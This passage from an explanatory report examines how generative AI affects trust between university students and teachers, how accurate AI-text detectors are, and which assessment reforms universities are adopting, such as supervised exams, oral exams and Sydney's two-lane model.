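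Luo calls the missing element "two-way transparency". Students had to disclose what they did, and one professor even asked for their chat records, but teachers did not explain how a disclosure would affect the mark. Teachers could also see the score that detection software gave students' work, but the students could not. According to Glessmer's (2025) summary of the study in *What does the availability of GenAI do to trust*, some students made a point of letting the teacher get to know them, in case they later needed the benefit of the doubt.

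Luo's 11 interviews can show why a student might hide permitted AI use, but not how many do. Kamel (2026), in *When it comes to AI, faculty are from Mars*, reports that 62% of students felt that lecturers viewed them with automatic suspicion, and that 57% hid AI use they believed was legitimate. Kamel attributes both figures to "a study of teacher‑student relationships" but does not give its name, sample or questions. Without a known sample, the figures cannot show how common suspicion or concealment is. The description resembles Luo's study, but the figures cannot come from those interviews, because no whole number of students out of 11 makes 62% or 57%.

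### When the teacher uses AI

Students also object when teachers use AI themselves. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT, 2026) held listening sessions with students and staff and published its report in August. Students said they noticed when instructors used AI for slides, feedback or grading while restricting it in assignments, and they saw this as a double standard. Many reacted badly when they had put time into an assignment and only a machine responded. A common complaint was that an AI-generated lecture gave them little reason to come to class.

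Students may resent teachers' use of AI most in marking, because they expect someone to have read their work. *How students perceived teachers using Generative AI* (2026), Student Voice AI's summary of a study by Bodong Yang, reports that students judged teachers who used AI by their care as well as their technical competence. A student who receives accurate comments from a chatbot could still conclude that the teacher did not care enough to read the essay.

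Some of the resentment may be about things few teachers do. In the MIT committee's survey, many instructors used AI for administration and for preparing assignments or notes, but far fewer used it for grading or individual feedback. The German students also overestimated how much their teachers used AI. Albers and colleagues suggest that students who overestimate this may feel more justified in using AI for their own assignments, but they did not test the idea.

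MIT's committee says the "social contract" is eroding, meaning the shared understanding of what education is for and what students, instructors and the university owe each other. Instructors said that having to police AI use harmed their connection with students, while students feared being wrongly accused. The committee calls this "an underground river of mutual suspicion". It worries that students will come to treat assignments as mere outputs and teachers as mere evaluators.

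These findings come from the listening sessions, which probably attracted people with strong views. The committee's survey had 1,632 responses, a 12% response rate, and asked about use and attitudes, not trust. Of the 163 people who added a concern of their own, 79 wrote about the effect on learning and only 7 about academic integrity or authorship.

AI can also weaken the student-teacher relationship without making anyone suspicious. The committee reports that fewer students now come to office hours. Route Fifty's *University students feel ‘anxious, confused and distrustful’ about AI in the classroom* (2025) describes students who found a chatbot less intimidating than a professor, including one who liked being able to ask it any number of questions without being judged. This helps shy students, but a teacher who has never spoken to a student has less basis for judging whether an odd-looking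 essay is the student's own work.

### Trust among classmates

Students often think their classmates misuse AI. In Bearman and colleagues' focus groups, participants frequently mentioned other students who had AI write a whole assignment, but nobody admitted to doing this themselves. The volunteers may have been unusually honest, or may not have wanted to confess in front of students from their own university. American teenagers also give high estimates of cheating at their schools, and these are just as hard to interpret.

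The problem has practical consequences in group work, because students share a mark. One student in the study by Bearman and colleagues complained about "lazy" group members who generated their part with ChatGPT, sometimes leaving the others to rewrite the whole report. Group projects had freeloaders long before chatbots, but their missing work used to be obvious. When a member pastes in a chatbot's text, the others have to check several fluent pages.

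It is unclear how widespread this resentment is. Only a few of the British undergraduates who said AI had worsened their experience complained about unfair classmates. In the same survey, 19% said unfairness to students who don't use AI made them less likely to use it, about the same as the year before. MIT's committee heard that fewer students were meeting in study groups, but called this evidence anecdotal. No study here measured whether students trust each other less as a result.

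### Does suspicion feed itself?

Teachers' suspicion and students' concealment could reinforce each other. If a teacher seems suspicious, admitting to AI use feels risky, so students hide even the use she allows. If she then finds out, that use looks like cheating, and she becomes more suspicious of the next class.

Suppose that in a class of 100 students, 60 use AI as the rules allow, 10 use it against the rules and 30 don't use it. If all 60 declare their use, the only undeclared users are the 10 rule-breakers. If half of the 60 don't declare it, the class has 40 undeclared users. A teacher who found out about all 40 and assumed they were cheating would think cheating was four times as common as it is.

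The evidence for this spiral is incomplete. Fear of accusation is well documented, but it can arise without any action by a teacher, as it did among the Australian students who feared non-existent checkers. The evidence that fear leads to concealment comes from a few interviews. In one Australian focus group, a student said he had not reported AI use that he considered honest, and feared harsh consequences if anyone found out. Fear can also lead students to avoid AI rather than hide it. One student Luo interviewed, a frequent ChatGPT user, avoided it for every assignment and even switched off Grammarly, a writing aid, so that she had nothing to hide.

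None of these studies followed teachers before and after they discovered undeclared AI use, so the idea that such discoveries make teachers more suspicious is conjecture. The German teachers' high estimates fit this idea, but reading a lot of news stories about cheating could also explain them.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of British undergraduates deterred from using AI by the risk of being accused of cheating fell by 11 percentage points, while the share who used AI for assessed work rose by 5 points. This doesn't look like a worsening spiral, but it is only mildly reassuring, because students may be just as afraid as before and use AI anyway.

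Many students also say they follow rules when they know what the rules are. In a study reported by Times Higher Education, most students denied using AI when it was forbidden. Some set their own limits. Only 21% of students in the YouGov poll said they would rely entirely on AI to write their papers if allowed, and many in the Australian focus groups felt their work should be their own, whatever the rules said.

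The share of students who understand the rules seems to vary a great deal. At MIT, 72% of undergraduates in a campus-wide survey agreed the university had given them adequate guidance on AI, and 75% in a student newspaper's survey said teachers' expectations were clear. Future Campus' *Students & AI* reports that only 32% in the Australian project felt they got clear guidance. The Australian figure is probably older, and MIT is not a typical university, so the gap may reflect time, place or both.

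There is less evidence on whether students consider their university's response fair. In another survey, reported in Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students*, 60% said their institution was adopting AI study tools fast enough, up from 45% two years earlier. But a student can approve of the tools and still expect unfair treatment in a misconduct hearing. MIT's surveys and listening sessions suggest a similar distinction. Most undergraduates there said they knew what their teachers expected, yet students still told the committee they feared a wrongful accusation, and clear rules don't help a student prove that she wrote her own essay.

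## Can detection software settle who wrote a text?

Detection software alone can't settle who wrote a text. The best AI detectors now wrongly flag very few essays that a person wrote alone, and they catch nearly everything a chatbot writes from a plain prompt. But a detector's result is an estimate that nobody can check against a source, and many essays mix a student's writing with a chatbot's.

### How detectors work

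Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is, because LLMs favour probable words. The detector runs an essay through a language model and records the probability the model assigns to each word. After "the patient was taken to the", a model would give "hospital" a high probability and "lighthouse" a very low one. The more often an essay uses the expected word, the more machine-like it looks. Some detectors also measure how much predictability varies across the text, since human writing tends to be less even. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on both measures.

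Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from large collections of labeled human and machine text. Nobody specifies which features a classifier should look for. Instead, it predicts each text's label, and the training procedure adjusts it when the prediction is wrong. Pangram is one such detector. Its developers also look for human texts that are easy to mistake for AI and train it further on those.

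Both kinds of detector respond to style, which is only a clue to who wrote something. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, before and after a human editor polished them. The two versions had the same author and content, but on manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

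A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text.

Unlike a detector, a watermark works only if the company that makes the model adds it. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model chooses more often from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half. In human text, about 50% would. A count of 140 out of 200 would occur by chance in fewer than one human text in ten million. This is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, but a university can use it only if the model's maker added a watermark and lets others check for it. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

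### What a flag is worth

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of the machine-written ones. The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on the false positive rate and on how many of the essays are machine-written.

| Essays that are machine-written | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged essays that are human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
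| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 5% | 4% | 450 | 380 | 46% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 2,700 | 21 | 0.8% |

In the first row, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 machine-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones. In the second, there are fewer machine-written essays to find and the detector wrongly flags more human-written ones, so only slightly more than half of the flagged essays are machine-written. Bayes' rule applies here again, so a lecturer can't judge how far to trust a flag from the detector's accuracy unless she also knows roughly how common machine-written essays are in her course.

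In *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*, Borek (2026) reports that one in ten Australian submissions contained more than 80% AI text, compared with 19.4% in the United States. Borek is an executive at Turnitin, which makes a plagiarism checker that many universities use and added an AI detector in 2023. The figures presumably come from that detector, so they would include its mistakes.

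### How accurate are the best detectors?

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on matching passages by four LLMs. With the threshold at the middle of each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%.

Text length affected how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing. The researchers also tuned a separate threshold for each genre, and with these settings no detector wrongly flagged more than about 1% of blogs, news articles, novels or résumés. On short product and restaurant reviews, the rates reached 2.4% for GPTZero, 2.2% for Originality.ai and 0.8% for Pangram.

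Originality.ai was the detector most affected by which model wrote the text. At the middle threshold, it missed 37% of passages by Claude Opus 4 but only 3% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two detectors missed no more than 3% from any model. Tuning the threshold for each genre cut Originality.ai's misses to below 5% in all of them. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test, and the best settings differed widely (0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés). A lecturer can't tune the threshold this way without already knowing which essays are AI-generated.

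They also tested an open-source detector trained on text from GPT-2, a model from 2019. It wrongly flagged at least 90% of the human passages at every fixed threshold they tried, so an old free detector may give nearly worthless results.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three companies' detectors on text from newer LLMs and 495 human passages by 99 established authors. Pangram and GPTZero didn't flag any of the human passages as AI-written. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, of which 16 were passages of fiction. All three detected at least 99% of the text that LLMs wrote from a basic prompt. Detectors can be less accurate when AI text has been altered or disguised, so a clean result doesn't show that a student wrote the essay.

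Zero mistakes in 495 passages is a strong result, but the true false positive rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.6%, a test of that size would still produce no mistakes about one time in twenty, and the detector would wrongly flag about 54 students in a set of 9,000 human-written essays. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, because five passages by one author are not five independent tests.

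Neither test used student essays. The closest evidence comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran detectors on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Any flag on an essay written before ChatGPT's release counts as a mistake, as it did for old web pages.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
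|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | Passages by established authors | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |

By 2025, GPTZero classed 29% of the essays in that programme as AI-written, although the rules banned AI. The third row of the earlier table shows a similar situation, in which fewer than one flag in a hundred is wrong. A flag is therefore usually right when AI use is common and the detector is good.

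None of the three tests included Turnitin, the detector behind most of the disputes described below. The results for Pangram and GPTZero show what good software can do, but not how well Turnitin works.

### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and one flagged nearly 98%, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their wording more predictable. Goldbach (2026) still cites the 61% figure in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* as evidence that detection has failed.

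That result was a fair warning about the detectors of its time, but it is a poor guide to the best current ones. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that their detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. There were so few false flags that the study could have missed a modest difference, but not a rate anywhere near 61%. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also notes that Liang's dataset was small and that carefully built detectors need not have this bias. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded that its detector showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

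Older and free detectors remain a risk. Park and colleagues measured false positive rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. A detector that flags every manuscript probably has a badly set threshold, and the study can't measure bias because it had no native speakers for comparison. It does show that detectors vary too much for a single error rate to describe them all. Autistic writers have also reported false accusations, but the evidence for that group is still anecdotal.

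### Accurate on average, unreliable in a single case

MIT's committee wrote in August 2026 that detection software is "quite unreliable", two months after Epoch AI had collected the versions of the detectors it tested. The committee's view and the test results may differ partly because a university's experience depends on which detectors its instructors used. But someone can accept every figure in the tests and still agree with the committee that the software is unreliable for judging an individual student.

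A detector's error rate, measured across thousands of essays, doesn't show whether the detector is right about the one essay a misconduct panel has to judge. A plagiarism report shows the copied passage next to its source, so the student can compare them. An AI detector gives only a number, and if that number is wrong, the report contains nothing that would reveal the error and no source for an innocent student to dispute.

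Small false-positive rates also add up over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who writes 30 essays, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 26% chance of at least one. At 0.1% per essay, the chance is 3%.

Irrelevant details can also change a detector's verdict. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks left over from file conversion, but kept the applicants' own words the same, the detector's label changed for 1,015 essays. Of those, 865 went from AI to something else. The changes affected only 2.7% of the essays, but the detector was unreliable for those applicants.

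Mixed writing is harder to classify. The tests used text written entirely by humans or entirely by machines, so every verdict was either right or wrong. If a student writes a draft and asks a chatbot to make it sound more academic, GPTZero could correctly label the result "AI written", because that category includes human text rewritten by AI. Yet the ideas, the argument and the first draft would still be hers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes two ways to label lightly edited text, as AI output or as assisted human work, and explains that error rates based on one can't be compared with error rates based on the other.

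Detectors that offer a "mixed" label can still wrongly flag human writing. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as AI use, Pangram's false positive rate on the 2022 essays rose from 0.1% to 2.8%, and 12% of that year's applicants had at least one essay wrongly flagged.

Even a perfect detector would not settle whether a student had committed misconduct. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) notes that a high score could reflect AI use that the student had disclosed. Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, reports that academics disagree about where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins.

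### The referrals at Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes the best-documented case of large-scale accusations. Internal documents showed that Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals, and that it dismissed any case immediately if Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC suggest that staff had regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

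One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. In the meantime, her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes was part of why she didn't get a graduate job. A paramedic student received a report attributing 84% of his essay to AI. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. Staff asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, so in practice the accused had to prove their innocence.

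Nobody has shown that the university falsely accused 6,000 people, although some coverage gave that impression. If the disputed total and the university's own dismissal rate are both right, it dismissed about 1,500 referrals, some possibly for lack of proof. The university won't say how many students it wrongly accused.

Australian Catholic University (2025) announced in March 2025 that it would turn the detector off, at first as a pilot. Lecturers could still refer suspected cases, but had to supply other evidence. The university also stopped asking for search histories, introduced training on ethical AI use for staff and students, and said it had sped up its investigations. Internal documents show that the university had known of problems with the detector for more than a year.

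Courts have started to look at how universities handle such cases. Newsday reported that in January 2026, a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, a student it had found guilty of using AI. The judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The law firm LCW explains that Adelphi had not followed its own procedures, and that the administrator who made the original decision also handled the appeal. The ruling is mainly about fair process, so universities can still use detectors as long as they listen to the student.

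### Who has switched detectors off, and who keeps them

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors, lists six other American research universities that have banned the detector's use in integrity cases, including Berkeley, Indiana and Michigan State. Davis calculates that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the software would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of the 148,547 pieces of work it scanned in one term.

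The memo doesn't compare this with the number of correct flags. Under the assumptions in the first row of the earlier table, the detector would have made about 1,340 wrong flags and 13,400 correct ones. The university's own hearings provide better evidence. In a third of AI cases between 2023 and 2025, the board found the student not responsible because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's report. These findings don't establish whether the students used AI.

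Other universities had different reasons, not all of them about accuracy. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* objects that staff can't see how the software reaches its score. The University of Cape Town also decided to disable the feature, which Daily Maverick's *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025) welcomed because of false positives. The University of New England in Australia no longer needs the detector because it allows AI in some tasks and supervises the rest. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania had a problem with the contract terms, according to its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). The University of Southampton's *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* explains that the university is leaving Turnitin altogether because the company plans to train AI on students' work.

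It isn't clear whether most institutions are moving toward AI detectors or away from them. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) describes universities moving away from them, while *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (Sharkey, 2026) describes colleges increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to the systems students use to submit work.

The best argument for keeping a detector is that a flag can show a busy lecturer where to look. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records complaints from Washington State staff who had used the detector this way, especially in online courses with a lot of writing. They pointed out that the university already prohibited using a score as the sole basis for a case, so the memo had largely condemned a misuse of the tool.

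The arithmetic supports them if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first. In the second row of the table, the detector flags 450 machine-written essays and 380 human ones. Suppose the lecturer then checks the references and finds invented ones in 20% of the machine-written essays and 2% of the human ones. That leaves 90 machine-written essays and about 8 human ones, so the share of innocent students falls from 46% to 8%. An invented reference is also a fault whoever wrote the essay, and the lecturer can show it to the student. A second detector would help much less, because it could easily make the same mistake.

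This works only if people do the second check. Australian Catholic University is an example of what can happen when cases pile up. A University of Melbourne student told the student union, UMSU, about a hearing that lasted around five minutes. The panel asked one question, conceded that the technology was unreliable, and dropped the allegation a week later.

If a university switches the software off, staff must rely on their own judgment, which may be less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, half of which were AI-written according to GPTZero. About a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written were human-written according to GPTZero. Students at Australian Catholic University were still complaining of false accusations months after the university stopped using its detector. One wrote that the university had apparently accused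 her of using AI to invent a patient's heart rate, and asked how else she was supposed to write it.

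## Do new rules and new forms of assessment protect integrity?

Rules about AI mainly protect integrity among students who already mean to follow them. Supervised and spoken assessments give much better evidence of what a student can do alone, but they take a lot of staff time and don't test some kinds of learning. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether students learn more or cheat less after a university adopts these assessments.

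Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, distinguish "discursive" changes, which are instructions that students can ignore, such as "Use AI only for brainstorming", from "structural" changes, which alter how the task works, such as moving an essay into an exam hall. They argue that universities rely too heavily on instructions, and that "traffic light" schemes for AI use create an "enforcement illusion". Drivers who run a real red light can be caught on camera and fined, but nobody monitors a student writing at home.

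### From bans to menus

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reports that universities at first treated AI use as misconduct. Since August 2023, Harvard has offered its teachers three sample policies: one encouraging AI, one mixed and one banning it. The Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, reports that most professors simply pasted in the policy banning AI.

Outright bans are now rare in written policies. Of the 55 documents that Ansari examined, 4 prohibit AI by default, 24 permit it within limits and 14 leave the decision to staff. More than half define named categories of use. These counts are a rough guide, because nearly half of the documents are British, nine come from a single university and about ten are publishers' rules for authors.

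In August 2026, MIT's committee proposed a menu of four policies, which a teacher can apply to a whole course or to one assignment.

| Policy | What students may do | Where the committee thinks it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Use any AI for any purpose | Courses that mainly assess students in class without AI, or projects too ambitious for current tools |
| Limited | Use AI to brainstorm, edit, debug or explain, but not to produce a substantial part of the solution | Many MIT courses, especially where independent problem solving is central |
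| Required | Use AI in the way the assignment specifies | Assignments that teach students to work with AI or criticise its output |
| Prohibited | Nothing | No course suggested |

The committee warns that policing AI use outside class is "essentially impossible", so a total ban risks both undetected violations and false accusations. The same problem affects the limited policy, which the committee expects to suit many courses. If teachers can't tell whether a student used a chatbot, they also can't tell whether it edited the student's paragraph or wrote it. People also disagree about what counts as support, and some think an AI-written outline goes too far.

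The menu makes expectations clearer. The student who pasted in a chatbot's section on trust would have broken the limited policy but not the unrestricted one. She would have been responsible for the invented reference under either, because the committee holds students responsible for everything they submit. The committee also wants instructors to give a reason for each policy, tied to what the course teaches. The menu is optional, and *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (Levy, 2026) confirms that MIT has no institute-wide requirement for autumn 2026.

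The University of Sydney rejects graded scales for unsupervised work. In its *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, staff argue that any restriction they can't enforce makes the assessment less valid. This is right about what a mark can prove, but it slightly understates the value of rules. In the British survey described earlier, two thirds of AI users said they would not use it where their instructions prohibited it. A rule that most students obey changes how most of a class works, though it also leaves them competing with students who break it.

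### What happens to people who disclose

Many policies ask students to declare how they used AI. Ansari found that institutions value these declarations, but that many students seem to skip them even when they are compulsory. One reason may be that people who disclose their AI use are trusted less.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In all of them, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

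Students in the grading experiment also trusted the professor who used AI less than one who used a teaching assistant, so they were not just objecting to delegation (Glessmer, 2025). Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the loss of trust. People who often used AI reacted similarly, though the effect was weaker among those who thought well of the technology. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by Schilke and Reimann, found that disclosure made people seem less committed to their work, less authentic and less typical of their role.

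Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, but whether that gives students a reason to disclose depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose disclosing AI use lowers a teacher's trust in a student by 16 points and exposure would lower it by 30. If the student cares only about that trust, she does better by hiding her AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below 53%. The chance is probably far lower than that for permitted use in an essay written at home.

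None of those three results involves a teacher judging a student, but a study by Vetter and colleagues (2025) comes closer. According to a summary by the University of Economics – Varna, students who disclosed their AI use were more likely to face accusations than students who hid it. The summary gives no rates, and students who disclose may also use AI more.

Disclosure can still protect trust in the long run. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, tested public health messages on 1,500 people. When told at the start that AI had written a message, people found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but they did not lose confidence in the institution behind it. Revealing the AI use afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that only some kinds of disclosure reduce readers' trust in news. The loss of trust may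 also fade as AI use becomes ordinary, though the University of Arizona, where Schilke and Reimann work, says this is still unknown. A teacher could promise that declaring permitted use will never affect a mark, but whether students would believe her is a matter of opinion.

### Supervised written exams

An invigilated exam establishes who wrote the answers, as long as nobody has smuggled in a device. The University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* lists smart glasses, rings and earpieces among the things supervisors must now control.

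Supervision seems to prevent students from using chatbots. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared the time students spent on online maths questions before and after ChatGPT's release. In unsupervised assessments, time spent on word problems, which chatbots answer easily, fell by 11.6% relative to time spent on graph problems, which were harder for chatbots. This relative time did not change in supervised assessments.

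In spring 2026, the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students at Brown University a take-home midterm that they were supposed to complete without books or other help. They averaged 96 out of 100, although the averages on earlier, easier midterms had been between 65 and 80. He then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or missed the exam. The other 59 averaged 48.8 on the final, down from 95.7 on the midterm. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI.

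Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, tested whether nerves, a harder exam or other innocent causes could explain the scores. If both exams measured the same ability, students who did better on the midterm should generally have done better on the final, even if everyone's score dropped. The correlation between students' two scores should have been about 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06. Chatbot-written midterms would produce this pattern, as would a final that tested largely different material. The scores can't be used to determine which happened or to identify anyone who cheated.

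Unsupervised test scores were a better guide to ability before chatbots. Topaz and Bahl cite an analysis of 49 studies in which unsupervised test-takers scored only 0.2 standard deviations higher than supervised ones. In the few studies that tested the same people both ways, the correlation between their two scores was 0.58. The Brown case involved only one class, and it made the news because it was extreme.

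Many teachers were slow to move to supervised exams. When ChatGPT appeared, about 60% of a typical student's grade at the Midwestern university studied by Zumel Dumlao and colleagues depended on work that AI could do, and this share barely changed at first. The move is clearer now. Princeton held 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later, according to figures that Topaz and Bahl cite. Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that take-home exams as teachers knew them are "a thing of the past", and he no longer counts homework towards the grade. *To Police or to Guide* (2026) describes computing teachers who have moved between 10% and 100% of the grade into supervised tests. One of these teachers fails any student who scores below 50% across the exams.

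Supervised, timed exams are fairly economical, since a few invigilators can watch hundreds of people, but they restrict what a course can test. A two-hour history exam, for example, can't show whether a student can spend a month in an archive and change her mind. Chirikov, whose Texas study found grade inflation in courses with a lot of writing and coding, objects that timed exams test a narrow range of skills. MIT's committee is similarly concerned that a short exam can't show whether students can solve hard problems independently and with a lot of thought, which an MIT degree has long signalled. It also expects students to put less effort into long problem sets and projects if these count for less.

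Timed exams may also disadvantage students who write slowly, panic easily or work in a second language. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, warn that a retreat to such exams could worsen existing inequities. Some of this disadvantage depends on how the exam is designed. One computing teacher in *To Police or to Guide* hands out a reference sheet, because the exam isn't meant to test memory.

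### Oral exams

In an oral exam, students must answer follow-up questions that neither they nor a chatbot could fully prepare for. American universities have little tradition of such exams but are trying them. *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (Gecker, 2026) describes an "oral defense" in a biomedical engineering class at Cornell, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania runs workshops for staff who want to give oral exams.

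The main obstacle to oral assessment is time. At a workshop for computing teachers described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), scale was the most consistent objection. At 15 minutes per student, one examiner would need 75 hours to assess 300 students, or about two working weeks, not counting preparation or breaks. Teaching assistants can share the work, but then different students face different examiners. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) notes that consistency depends on scripting the questions, which reduces the freedom to follow up on a vague answer.

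Oral exams are hard on anxious students, although the same paper cites a programme, run in courses of several hundred students, in which stress fell after the first exam. Students who need extra time to process speech may have a more lasting problem. *The Conversational Exam* (2026) reports that its teachers found the format intense to organise and are considering a formal exemption when a disability adjustment would change an essential part of the course. Examiners also know whom they are marking, so oral exams lack the protection against bias that anonymous scripts give. Oral exams also reveal little about whether a student can write.

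AI can conduct oral exams much more cheaply than people can. At New York University, a voice agent examined 36 students for $15, or 42 cents each, according to The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams*. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), which reports on this class and the next one, argues that closed-book exams could not have included the open-ended questions about students' own projects that made the course worthwhile. Many students found the exam stressful but accepted that it worked, according to VnExpress' *AI rise in classroom pushes professors back to old-style oral exams*. Exams run by AI still need supervision, however. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR* lists online oral exams among the formats that AI tools now threaten.

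### Coursework followed by a conversation

Questioning students about work they did at home keeps the long assignment and adds a check on it. MIT's committee recommends this combination.

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports a trial of AI-led oral questioning with 247 students on an operating systems course. An AI system questioned students about programs they had submitted, and a separate AI grader without direct access to the code marked their answers. The average of each student's two oral scores correlated with their overall grade average at 0.47, while code quality showed no such relationship. This suggests that students' explanations distinguished stronger students from weaker ones when working code no longer did. The correlation is moderate, though, and grade averages may include AI-assisted work.

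Teachers can use a conversation like this to check that a student understands a program, but not that she wrote it. She could have a chatbot write the program, study it for an evening and explain every line. That may be acceptable if the course is meant to teach how operating systems work, but if it is meant to teach programming, she has avoided the main task. Teachers can partly address this by asking students to change their code on the spot, an idea also raised at the computing workshop.

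A student who wrote every word of her coursework may explain it badly in a conversation about it because she is nervous or has forgotten it. Teachers at the workshop asked how to tell an honest low grade from misconduct. The safest approach may be not to try, and to mark the conversation separately without treating a poor performance as proof of cheating. The conversation still takes as much examiner time as any other oral exam, in addition to the time spent marking the coursework.

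### Records of drafting

Some teachers ask students to write on a platform that saves every version. MIT's committee gives the example of a student who submits work within minutes when it would normally take hours. A saved history can also help an honest student who faces an accusation. Students often find it useful to see how their ideas developed.

A version history records typing, but it doesn't show where the words came from. A student can slowly retype a chatbot's essay from another screen. Ansari distinguishes changes that add temporary friction from changes that provide assurance, and a version history mostly adds friction. Collecting histories takes almost no staff time, but reading them takes more. A student who drafts on paper or in another language may also have a history that looks suspicious.

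Writing the first draft by hand in class is more secure. Higher Ed Dive reports that MIT's committee suggests this for the early stages of a project, with regular deadlines and feedback at each stage. A handwritten draft shows that the student started with some ideas of her own, although a chatbot could still write the final version.

### Sydney's two lanes and Australia's regulator

Since supervising everything would take too much time, the University of Sydney divides all assessment into two "lanes". Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. Open assessments are unsupervised, and according to the university's slides, teachers may not ban or restrict AI in them. Teachers can only advise students on which uses will help them learn. The university lists 13 types of secure task and 16 types of open task.

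The university's size helps explain this choice. In 2024, its students made more than 2.2 million submissions and sat about 287,000 exams and in-semester tests, equal to around 13% of the number of submissions. Sydney therefore wants to place secure tasks at important points in a degree instead of in every unit. Students could, for example, have to pass one at the end of each year. Its staff say that students who bypass the learning in open tasks will fail the secure ones.

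That holds only for students who learn too little to pass. In the earlier example of two students whose own work deserves 80 and 50, both would pass a secure task that requires 50. If open essays then determined the grade, both could get 80 by using a chatbot. A compulsory supervised task therefore guarantees a minimum standard but doesn't restore the ranking. Some Sydney departments are considering grading only the secure tasks and making the open ones pass or fail. This would restore the ranking but weaken students' incentive to work on the open tasks, since the university itself says marks encourage effort.

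The non-binding guidance by Lodge and colleagues, commissioned by Australia's regulator, TEQSA, describes three routes: planning secure tasks across a whole degree, requiring at least one in every unit, or combining the two. In a degree with 24 units, the second route requires at least 24 secure tasks, each with staff who know how to run it, but teachers can start quickly because each changes only their own unit. Planning across the degree requires fewer tasks but much more coordination. It suits professional degrees such as medicine better than flexible degrees in which students choose most of their units.

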